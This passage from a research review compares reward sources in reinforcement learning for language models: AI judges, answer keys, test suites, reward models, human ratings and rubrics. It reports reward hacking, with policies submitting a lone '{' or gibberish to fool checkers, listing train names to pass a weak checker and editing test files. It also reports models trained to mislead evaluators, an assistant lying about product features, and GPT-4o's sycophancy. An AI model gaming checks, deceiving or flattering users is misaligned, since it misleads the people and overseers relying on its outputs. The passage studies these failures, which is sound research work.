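Planted errors are usually simpler than those of a real judge or test suite. Egashira and colleagues mostly used one rule at a time, on arithmetic. In one experiment, they combined the false positives for "Certainly" with the false negatives for English and rejected any output that met both conditions. Qwen switched to Chinese and stopped writing the keyword, so it was only delayed. OLMo collapsed, although the "Certainly" rule alone had only made it plateau.

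But some of the rules are realistic. Egashira and colleagues based the keyword errors on known weaknesses of AI judges. They also tested near misses on an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It collapsed under loose tolerances and reached a plateau at one part in 10,000, the tolerance Xin found in a real answer checker.

Plesner and colleagues' results with AI judges suggest that real errors can do much more harm than random flips. They replaced the unit tests with a judge that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B finished at 0.652, far below the 0.883 it reached with 10% of groups reversed, even though the judge accepted over 90% of correct results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, it finished at 0.869. They did only one training run with each judge, and the judges made different kinds of errors at different rates,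 so the experiment does not show which errors caused the damage.

Experiments with planted triggers also do not show how likely a policy is to find a real verifier's weaknesses. The instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the trigger "python" during training, so it learned almost as if the verifier had no errors. The same false positives left the two base models giving almost no correct answers.

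## Experiments that swap one source of reward for another

Researchers study how policies respond to real verifiers by training copies of one policy on the same problems, each with a different verifier. These experiments come closest to directly comparing rewards based on outcomes with rewards based on judgements.

### An AI judge in place of the answer key

Wang's experiment on school arithmetic, described earlier as an example of a Goodhart effect, is the most direct comparison. Wang paired two small policies with eight AI judges in 12 combinations and, as a control, trained both policies on the answer key. The table covers the larger policy, which solved 61% of 200 held-out problems before training. The second column gives the chance that the untouched judge scored a right answer above a wrong one.

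| Reward | Right answer scored above wrong one | Largest gain during training (points) | Solved after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 judge, 1.5 billion parameters | 68% | +3.7 | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 judge, 3 billion | 70% | −0.5 | 44% |
| Qwen3 judge, 0.6 billion | 70% | +0.3 | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 3 billion | 81% | +3.0 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 7 billion | 87% | +3.4 | 61% |
| Answer key | – | +5.5 | 65% |

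None of the 12 combinations gained more than 4 points at any stage, averaged over its runs, and the larger policy lost up to 18 points when trained with the weakest judges. This is strong evidence against training on a weak judge, but much weaker evidence against training on a good one. After 150 steps, the policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter judge was 4 points behind the policy trained on the key, and the standard error of a score on 200 problems is about 3.5 points. Training on the key produced a clearer gain of 5.4 points on a separate 500-problem test, but Wang did not run that test on the larger policy's judge-trained copies. The control also had only two runs per policy, compared with two to four for each judge.

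The judges' graded scores also changed how training rewarded right answers. The answer key gives two right answers in a group the same reward. A judge nearly always scores one of them higher, and GRPO then makes the more plausible one more probable. Even a judge that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would therefore train the policy partly on plausibility.

The density of the reward signal also changed. At the start of the control runs, about 23% of the smaller policy's sampled answers were right. If all problems were equally hard, 12% of its groups of eight answers would contain no right answer and so provide no learning signal when graded with the answer key. The real share must be higher because some problems are harder than others.

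Comparisons among the judges avoid both problems because all of them gave graded scores. The better a judge separated right from wrong answers before training, the less its acceptance of wrong answers rose later (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Accuracy therefore still mattered when density was roughly constant. Across model families, a judge's size was a poor substitute for its accuracy. Late in the smaller policy's training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 47% of wrong answers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge accepted 76%, and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge accepted 89%. An experiment with only one AI judge could have found an acceptance rate almost anywhere in that range, depending on the judge used.

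Another possible explanation is that judges fail sooner when they are only slightly more capable than the policy. Two of Wang's combinations count against this. The gap in ability was wider between the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter judge than between the larger policy and the 7-billion-parameter judge, but the smaller policy fooled its judge about 3.5 times sooner. Twelve combinations are too few to settle the question, particularly as they share judges and policies.

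The result also depended on how Wang measured accuracy. During training with the 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the larger policy's sampled answers that were correct rose from 51% to 74%. Wang then tested the policy on held-out problems in two ways, by sampling answers at random as in training and by always taking the most probable next token. By step 50, accuracy had risen by 23 points on the first test but by only 3.5 points on the second (95% interval −2.4 to 9.4). Training had mostly made the policy more consistent in giving answers that were already likely. Training on the answer key had much the same effect by step 50. An experimenter who stopped at that step and tested only sampled answers would have reported a large benefit from a judge that did not have the answers.

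### Scoring each attempt twice

Researchers can track the gap between reward and goal by scoring every training attempt with two verifiers and using only one for the reward. *SeekJudge* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer, using three model-based judges and the rule-based checks of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. When a judge called CUAJudge supplied the reward, the share of attempts it accepted rose by 30.1 percentage points over 75 training steps, but the share that passed the rule-based checks rose by only 5.1 points. With the paper's own judge, the two rises were 13.7 and 9.5 points. With the third judge, OS-Themis, the rise in accepted attempts exceeded the rise in attempts that passed the checks by 2.9 points.

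For the policy trained on OSWorld's rules, the unconfirmed rise is zero by definition, because the same rules supply both the reward and the check. It therefore isn't evidence that rules resist exploitation. Wang's control has a milder version of this problem, because the program that gave the reward in training also marks the held-out answers, although those answers are to new problems.

A judge is a doubtful gold reward for similar reasons. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares judges that reason before scoring with judges that do not, on tasks without a checkable answer. Policies trained with either kind of small judge eventually earned very high rewards from that judge. When a much larger judge scored the outputs, the scores of policies trained with non-reasoning judges had fallen to a very low level, while those of the other policies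 had declined less. But the larger judge can also make mistakes, and the experiment does not measure an outcome to check it against. According to Wang, some of the success of policies trained with reasoning judges came from adversarial outputs that exploit the larger judge.

### A model that rechecks the rules' refusals

In their training experiments, Huang and colleagues used the same answer key in every condition and changed only how answers were matched to it. One condition used only a rule-based checker. In the others, a language model checked again each answer that the rules had rejected. Because the model could only add rewards, the swap reduced false negatives but added false positives. On prepared examples, the combined checker accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than the rules alone, and more than 98% of the answers it accepted were correct.

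A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 55.0% on a set of maths benchmarks when trained with the rules alone, and 57.3% when trained with an off-the-shelf model as a second checker. Adding some judgement to an outcome-grounded objective helped in this case, presumably because the policy no longer lost rewards for right answers written in an unusual form.

The researchers then fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter second checker. Among answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were correct from 68% to 73%. After about 450 training steps, the policy learned to submit a lone "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the checker often accepted. The training reward rose sharply, while the reward according to GPT-4o, the reference judge, fell steeply. The paper reports a score of 55.6% for this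 condition, but that is the best score during the run, so it does not show the collapse.

Rewards from another learned checker, xVerify, stayed within 0.004 of the reference throughout training. xVerify outputs a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggest that text in an answer can steer a checker's written reasoning towards the wrong verdict, which would make a checker without such reasoning less vulnerable. These results show that policies do not always exploit a learned checker, and that higher accuracy on prepared examples does not always prevent exploitation, since fine-tuning made the other checker both more accurate and easier to exploit.

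### Three tests or a hundred

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, kept the source of the reward the same but changed its quality. In both conditions, the model was rewarded for writing programs that passed tests. One condition used the original tests from the Python benchmark MBPP, about 3 per task, and the other replaced them with about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 tasks for 400 steps, five times per condition, with the same random seeds in both.

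The policies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward. On 292 held-out problems, they scored 0.20 points lower (90% interval from 0.42 higher to 0.74 lower). Zhang had decided beforehand to accept a loss of less than 1.5 points, and the upper bound on the loss was 0.75.

That bound is large relative to the gains from training. Averaged over the held-out problems, both conditions gained only about 2 points over the starting model, so a loss of 0.75 points would be at least a third of the benefit. Scoring the held-out programs with the extended suite should favour the policies trained on it, but they still gained almost no advantage, which makes the result more convincing. For two other small models in the study, Zhang rescored the programs by requiring them to pass both suites, and the gap between conditions changed by at most about a tenth of a point.

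The extended test suite is also imperfect. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests and failed the extended ones. About 48% were wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%). In other cases, the extended tests rejected acceptable code, used inputs that the task did not allow, or required a convention that the task did not mention. The first version of the audit estimated the share of wrong programs at 69%, but the estimate fell as Zhang found more faults in the tests. Switching to the extended suite therefore reduced false positives but added some false negatives.

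The 8.37-point difference is also mostly due to one set of tests being harder than the other. If the policy had been learning to exploit the original tests, wrong programs should have made up a growing share of its rewards. Their share was close to its long-run level from the first steps and did not grow over 400 steps. Runs of 800 steps with the two other models showed no growth either, though a modest rise could have gone undetected in one of them.

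The way GRPO calculates advantages explains part of this. When a right program and a wrong one both pass, they get the same advantage, and training favours neither. If every passing program in a group is wrong, training reinforces only wrong code, but this happened in about 12% of the groups that had any passing program. Even then, the policy had little repeated wrong code to learn from. On the task that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. The untrained models already produced most of the characteristic wrong outputs that Zhang traced, at similar or higher rates among the programs that passed only the original tests.

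This is good news, but Zhang limits the finding to small models on short tasks. A stronger policy on longer tasks may find ways to pass that were beyond the models in this experiment.

### Two checkers, one with a shortcut

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) also compared two conditions without a judge and got a very different result. Their puzzles describe several trains and state which ones travel east. The model has to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". One checker applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the stated directions. A model can pass this check without finding a rule by writing that train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west, and so on. The other checker renames the trains before applying the rule, so a real rule still works but a list of the old names fails.

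The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with each checker, and tracked both scores in both runs. With the first checker, the scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the training reward kept climbing while the stricter score levelled off, and the gap between them reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero.

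One run per condition is too few to show how reliably or when the shortcut appears. A gap near zero shows that the second policy did not list names, but not that it became better at finding rules. Still, the two runs differed only in the checker, and the timing of the split is hard to attribute to density or noise. Both checkers use fixed rules and the same facts about the trains, but the weaker one doesn't test whether the answer is a rule.

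Comparisons of finished models support the same conclusion. On 1,000 of these puzzles, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model never used the shortcut, while Olmo 3.1, which had more reinforcement learning in the same set-up, used it 13 times. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini never used it at the lowest reasoning setting but used it more than 80 times at the highest. The models that Helff and colleagues believe had no training of this kind did not use it. These models differ in many other ways, so the training runs are better evidence.

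### Why the results differ

In the four experiments, the effect of a swap did not depend only on the source of the reward. If it had, the largest effects would have appeared where a judgement replaced a fact, and swaps between outcome-grounded objectives would have made little difference.

| Experiment | Does the source change? | What else changes | Can one trick earn reward on many problems? | Did the gap between reward and trusted score grow? |
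|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Yes, from answer key to judge | Density, and some conditions have fewer runs | Yes, writing a plausible solution | Yes, especially with weak judges |
| Huang and colleagues | Partly, a model rechecks refusals | Fewer false negatives | Yes, with the fine-tuned checker | Only with the fine-tuned checker |
| Zhang | No | Fewer false positives, more false negatives | None found | No |
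| Helff and colleagues | No | Whether a list of names passes | Yes, listing names | Yes, with the checker that accepts lists |

The fourth column matches the results better than the second, in line with Li, Pandey and Chen's multiplication experiment. A lone "{" or a list of names can work on every problem, but Zhang found no such trick for the MBPP tests. This explanation accounts for why Helff and colleagues' weak checker did much more harm than Zhang's weak tests, which did little, but four experiments with different tasks, models and lengths can't prove it.

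A trick also has to turn up in the policy's outputs before training can reward it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two requirements in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = outputs per step × share of outputs that use the trick × judge's acceptance rate for it

With 256 outputs per step, a trick that appears in 4% of outputs and passes the judge half the time earns about five rewards per step. A trick that always passes but appears in only 0.5% of outputs earns about one reward per step. Someone who audited only the judge would rank the second trick as more dangerous, because they would see how often each trick passes but not how often it appears.

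They tested this on 14 known tricks, including a lone "{" and an answer consisting only of "Thought process:". Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never used these tricks on its own (19 times in 174,760 answers), so they mixed them into its fine-tuning data in varying amounts. Then they trained it on maths problems against seven real judges, each of which compared the policy's answer with the right one. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy came to exploit at least one trick. The first trick it came to exploit had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6.

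Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the policy's answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of its answers to easy ones, so a trick that passed got an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard problems. A judge that looks safe in an experiment on easy problems could therefore fail on hard ones.

Exposure also helps explain why, in Huang and colleagues' results, fine-tuning improved a checker's accuracy but then ruined the training run. Lyu and colleagues tested the same two checkers and found that the fine-tuned one accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. The fine-tuned checker was more accurate on ordinary answers, but on hard problems the policy exploited it in all three runs and exploited the original in one.

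Fixing a single weakness in the judge helped little. When Lyu and colleagues made the judge reject the trick that had dominated a run, another trick replaced it, and the first sign of exploitation came only 10 or 20 steps later. In some runs, a second trick with a higher acceptance rate eventually replaced the first, so exposure measured before training predicts how exploitation begins better than how it ends.

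Because the researchers planted the tricks, these runs show which trick prevails once several are available, but they show little about how soon an ordinary policy would find one. Without planting, exposure would have been about 70 times lower than it was for any trick that took hold first, and the three control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

Some of the cheating in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) arose without the researchers planting it. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target number, but it also receives the test file and may edit it. It is rewarded if the test file returns a pass. A gold reward, hidden from the model, measures whether the arithmetic solves the original problem. Of eight models trained directly on the test-file reward, two learned to cheat and the others mostly improved at the task.

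The researchers then took the models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept only solutions that passed the tests, but 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. One 7-billion-parameter model ended up cheating on 96% of problems. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the training with the same reward, cheating stayed close to zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems.

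Those last two runs used the same reward, so neither its source nor its density can explain the difference. If an experimenter compared a judge with a test suite but started the two conditions from differently fine-tuned models, a few bad examples in one model's fine-tuning data could easily have a larger effect than the change in reward source.

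## Learned reward models and human ratings as the proxy condition

Most chatbot requests, such as those for advice or a summary, have no correct answer to check against, so developers usually train a reward model on people's preferences. Whether such a model fairly represents "judgement" in an experiment depends on what its scores measure and what the raters knew when they chose.

### What a reward model's score means

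*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another answers that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of the model's last update, and suggests checking recent sources. The user prefers the second answer, but the label doesn't record whether this was because it was right, longer or more careful. A reward model has to infer the reasons from many such choices.

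Developers usually turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that for two responses A and B to the same prompt

probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The reward model is typically a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score. The difference between two responses' scores determines the predicted probability that a rater will choose one over the other. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If the model scores response A two points above response B and the rater chose A, the penalty (the negative logarithm of the predicted probability) is 0.13. If the rater chose B, the penalty is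 2.13, so training mostly corrects confident mistakes.

Only the difference between scores for the same prompt is meaningful. Adding ten points to both responses doesn't change the formula's result, so a score of 3 does not mean that a response is good, or that it is better than a response to another prompt with a score of 2. A one-point lead for response A could mean either that 73% of raters always prefer A or that every rater prefers A 73% of the time.

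Comparing a reward model with an answer key is complicated because the key gives every wrong answer a zero, while the reward model ranks wrong answers against each other. The best wrong answer therefore gets a positive advantage even when the whole group is wrong. An arbitrary offset in the reward model's scores does no harm under GRPO, but to report false positives or J, an experimenter must choose a score above which a response counts as accepted, and both figures depend on that choice.

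### A gold model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the standard experiment on optimising such scores in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, to find out how far a policy can optimise a reward model before quality falls. Asking people to rate outputs at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its score the gold score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model, tracking that model's score and the gold score.

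They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which an unchanged policy writes n responses and the small reward model picks one. To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the distribution of responses moves away from the original policy's. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the gold score followed these curves:

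best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α mostly determines the early gain and β the later loss, and their values depend on the small reward model. In best-of-n sampling with the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, with a gain of 1, when the small reward model selects from about 150 responses. With 22,000 responses, d is 3 and the gain has fallen to 0.75, even though the small reward model's score has kept rising.

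Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small models were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

Ordinary noise would not cause the fall in the gold score. Suppose the small model's score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Picking the highest score then selects partly for quality and partly for noise that raises the score, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real. Optimisation is then inefficient but never makes the output worse. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to the policy reaching outputs unlike those the small model was trained on, which fits the distinction between random and systematic errors.

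The weak point of this design is that the gold score is also a learned judgement, so the experiment measures how far two proxies diverge. If both models overrate long answers, padding raises both scores and is recorded as an improvement. The gold model may also be unreliable on the odd outputs that heavy optimisation produces, so a real improvement could be recorded as a decline. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. The design is a good way to study how a reward model departs from the source of its labels, but it can't show whether an outcome-grounded objective would have done better.

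Researchers still use the design because it makes labels cheap. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, had a gold model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 comparisons for reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. Once the data are the limit, doubling the gain means raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Letting the policy move further without collecting more comparisons brings no further gain and risks a decline. The result of a reward-model condition therefore depends on M and K, and an experimenter could make it look better or worse by changing either.

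*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) uses one reward model as the ground truth in some experiments and a different one in others, and has a GPT model compare responses from before and after training. If these measures agree, a finding is less likely to reflect one model's quirks, but all of them are judgements rather than measured outcomes.

### Reward models tested against answer keys

Tasks with known answers avoid this problem. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) used four reward models to select from 8,192 answers to each problem and checked the selected answers against a key. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to a single answer from the same policy.

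| Parameters of the reward model | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | MMLU (maths and chemistry) | MATH (advanced problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| 2 billion | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| 3 billion | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| 7 billion | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

With the weakest reward model, accuracy on school arithmetic first rose, then fell below its starting point as the number of answers grew. This suggests that the rise and fall Gao and colleagues reported did not occur only because they used a model as the ground truth. The other three reward models still helped on every task at 8,192 answers. However, this is a mild test, because the policy was not trained and so could not learn to write answers that the reward model overrates.

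*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result. Policies trained only on process reward model scores earned rewards above 0.9 out of 1 while solving fewer than 4% of problems from the AIME competition. The policies had only 1.5 billion parameters and might have solved few of these problems under any reward, so the high reward is more striking than the low accuracy.

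Training on a learned reward model can also work better than training on ground truth. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a policy trained with a process reward model averaged 41.1% on three maths benchmarks, compared with 38% for one trained on the answer key. Random rewards left accuracy at about 30%, so the gain depended on what was rewarded. *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (2024) likewise reports that a policy trained with a Bradley-Terry reward model solved maths problems better than one rewarded for matching the final answer. One possible reason is that the learned scores distinguished between outputs that the answer key treated as equal. Neither result is good evidence that the reward models were more accurate than the answer key.

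An answer key can also make a proxy look worse than it is. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on legal questions with a hand-written formula that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. However, answers were limited to 256 tokens, and the share that included a properly formatted yes or no fell from 90% to 11%. The model was right in 66% of the roughly 35 cases where it gave one. It may have learned to avoid giving a yes or no, or it may have reached the token limit first. Learned reward models can also favour length, so experiments that use them should count missing answers separately from wrong ones too.

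### Approval and correctness measured apart

A reward model can fail because it predicts raters' judgments poorly, or because it predicts them well but the judgments are wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the second kind of failure by measuring whether people approved of outputs separately from whether the outputs were correct.

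In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators did not know whether the output came from the model before or after training. They earned more for correct decisions.

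The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. One had learned from the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and the other from evaluations of answers and arguments in the same reading task. They had too few human evaluations to train a reward model for programming, so they instead rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. They chose this reward because evaluators wrote only about 2.4 simple tests per program.

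| Reward in training | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Evaluators' overall error rate rose by between 7 and 16 points, so even if training also made right outputs more persuasive, that did not offset the added mistakes on wrong ones. On programming, evaluators spent slightly more time on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. One evaluator was certain that a program was correct, and it passed all four of the evaluator's tests, but it passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests.

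Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself. Correctness then improved, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less. Neither task quite provides the comparison between outcomes and judgements that an experimenter would want.

In the programming task, both rewards came from running tests, two in one condition and an average of 34 in the other. If objectives are classified by the source of the score, this compares a weak outcome-grounded objective with a stronger one. The two tests predicted human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts predicted another's (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63), so they are a reasonable imitation of a hurried evaluator, but they are not a human rating. The result shows that a policy can still mislead people when its reward comes from executing code. Zhang found almost no harm from using three tests instead of about a hundred,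 but used short problems and did not deliberately choose the easiest tests.

In the reading task, the reward models' scores depended on the argument, whereas the correctness reward depended only on the chosen answer. Training on correctness therefore did nothing to make the arguments more convincing, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. Some of the drop in misplaced approval may come from leaving the argument out of the reward, which could be done with any reward. The correct answers also rested on human judgement, because three to five people had settled each one by reading the passage without a time limit. Those people differed from the evaluators mainly in having more time and in deciding before the model wrote anything to persuade them.

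### Ratings given after the consequences

If persuasion is the problem, raters could wait until they have seen how the advice turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. The assistant could see the prices and features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer then bought one product or none. In one condition, the customer rated the assistant right after the conversation. In the other, the customer rated it after learning something about the product they had bought.

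The researchers also computed the customer's true utility, which they did not use as a reward. It was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked a feature the customer needed. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $800 when the cheapest suitable television cost $600 would have a utility of 0.75.

Satisfaction rose during training on immediate ratings, while true utility fell below zero. One assistant told a customer who wanted an 8K screen that two of the televisions had one, when none did. Satisfaction and utility both rose during training on ratings given after the purchase, and the assistant trained this way truthfully said that no television had an 8K screen. Simulated restaurant and course recommendations gave similar results.

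The rater was the same in both conditions, so the experiment isolates the effect of what the rater knew. An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects from the product, and the assistant can change that expectation by lying, but lying doesn't change the product itself. Liang and colleagues argue that rating after the outcome keeps this advantage even if a model only simulates the outcome, and does so inaccurately, as long as the simulation does not depend on what the assistant said.

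In their experiment, a 70-billion-parameter language model simulated the customer, the ratings and the consequences. The researchers also tested the trained assistants on real people, who were better served by the assistant trained on later ratings and more satisfied with it, but these people did not provide the training signal. The later rating resembles the report of the person who has eaten the cake in Silver and Sutton's example, except that both the person and the cake are simulated. A third condition, trained directly on the utility formula, would show how much is lost by relying on ratings.

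### When a choice is the goal

People also react to outputs without anyone asking for a considered rating. They click a thumbs-up button, buy a product or vote. These are events in the world, so an experimenter might count them as outcomes.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update included other changes too, so this is not a controlled test of user feedback. OpenAI had tried the model on a small share of users beforehand, and they seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that something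 was slightly off. Testing whether users like a model is a poor check on a reward based on user approval, because both can favor flattery.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win sales, votes and social media engagement from simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The "buyers" and "voters" were a language model playing different characters, so the reward for sales was an AI judge's prediction of what people would choose, not the sales figure that real customers would have produced.

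Even then, whether a sale is an outcome would depend on the goal. One test is whether the developers would still count the choice as a success if the person made it because the model said something false. A company that cares only about revenue would have to count it, because the sale itself is the goal. Deceptive marketing is then a harm that its objective leaves out, not a Goodhart effect. Developers who want to help customers would not count it. For them, a purchase is the customer's prediction that the product will be suitable, and it can be as wrong as any other rating. Liang and colleagues treat purchases this way in their formula, which scores buying the wrong product below buying nothing.

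By the same test, human ratings can come close to measuring outcomes in matters of taste. If the goal is to tell jokes that a particular person finds funny, that person's laugh is about as close to the goal as a measurement can get, and their thumbs-up is nearly an outcome. A thumbs-up for medical advice is a proxy, because the person giving it probably can't check the advice. An experiment that pools thumbs-up clicks from all kinds of conversation therefore mixes near-outcomes with proxies.

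Later behaviour can help with the doubtful cases, because a customer who has kept a product for a year knows more about it than one who has just bought it. But a delayed choice is a better measure only if the model has not influenced the standard by which people choose, and Uesato and colleagues' hypothetical assistant would influence it.

### Describing a rating condition

"Human feedback" can describe any of these set-ups, and the differences between them are large enough to change a result:

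| Experiment | Who or what rated | What the rater knew | How the rating reached the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | A large reward model | The prompt and the response | Through a smaller reward model |
| Wen and colleagues, reading with the general reward model | Chatbot Arena users | Two responses to their own prompt | Through a reward model |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | Nobody | The results of two tests | Directly |
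| Liang and colleagues, immediate | A language model playing a customer | The conversation | Through a reward model or directly |
| Liang and colleagues, delayed | The same language model | The conversation and a simulated consequence | Through a reward model or directly |
| GPT-4o update | Users who chose to click | Their own conversation | Combined with other rewards |

An experimenter should state who the raters are and how they were recruited, because people who volunteer a click may differ from people paid to be accurate. The experimenter should also state the time limit, the tools and reference material available to raters, and whether they rate before or after any consequences occur. For a reward model, the experimenter should add the number of comparisons and the permitted KL divergence.

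One way to train directly on human ratings is to have a person score every output during training, but this is slow and expensive. Liang and colleagues instead used direct preference optimization, which adjusts the policy to fit a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy therefore gets no ratings of the new kinds of output it starts to produce.

If a reward model is trained on the ratings, new raters should also judge a sample of the final outputs, and the experimenter should check the same sample for correctness. If the reward model gives high scores to wrong outputs that the new raters reject, it has predicted human ratings poorly, and training it on more comparisons might fix the problem. If the raters also approve the wrong outputs, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators often did, a reward model that predicted ratings more accurately would reproduce the error.

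## Rubrics and checklists between outcomes and judgement

A preference label records which response a rater chose, but not why. A rubric states the reasons in advance, as a list of written criteria for one task. A verifier decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a formula combines these verdicts into a single reward. The same rubric can include criteria as factual as a unit test and as subjective as a star rating, so rubrics don't belong clearly on either side of a comparison between outcomes and judgements.

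### From criteria to a reward

The usual formula is a weighted sum. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it as

reward = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of weights

where the verdict is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. They give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls, which are mistakes to avoid, have a weight of 0.9, and a response earns it by avoiding the mistake.

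Suppose a parent asks what to do about a six-week-old baby with a fever, and the policy writes a short answer and a long one:

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the baby needs urgent medical care (essential) | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Lists warning signs (important) | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Explains how to take the baby's temperature (important) | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
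| Gives advice on feeding and fluids (optional) | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Does not recommend aspirin (pitfall) | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| Reward | | 1.9 / 3.6 = 0.53 | 2.6 / 3.6 = 0.72 |

The long answer omits the critical advice and still scores higher. If these two answers made up a GRPO group, the long one would get an advantage of +1 and the short one −1. The ranking would reverse only if the essential criterion had a weight above 1.7, the combined weight of the three criteria that only the long answer meets. Each added minor criterion that only the long answer meets raises that threshold.

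Gunjal and colleagues also tried a holistic version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. A sensible judge could then mark the long answer down heavily for its omission, but the trade-off between criteria depends on the judge's opinion.

An answer key fits the same formula because it is a rubric with one criterion, which a program checks. Gunjal and colleagues therefore describe rewards based on checkable answers as a special case of rubric rewards. So we can't tell from the word "rubric" alone which experimental condition a reward belongs to.

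### Who writes the criteria and who checks them

Where a rubric falls between outcome and judgement depends partly on who wrote the criteria, whether they worked from a reference answer, and whether a program or a model checks each criterion.

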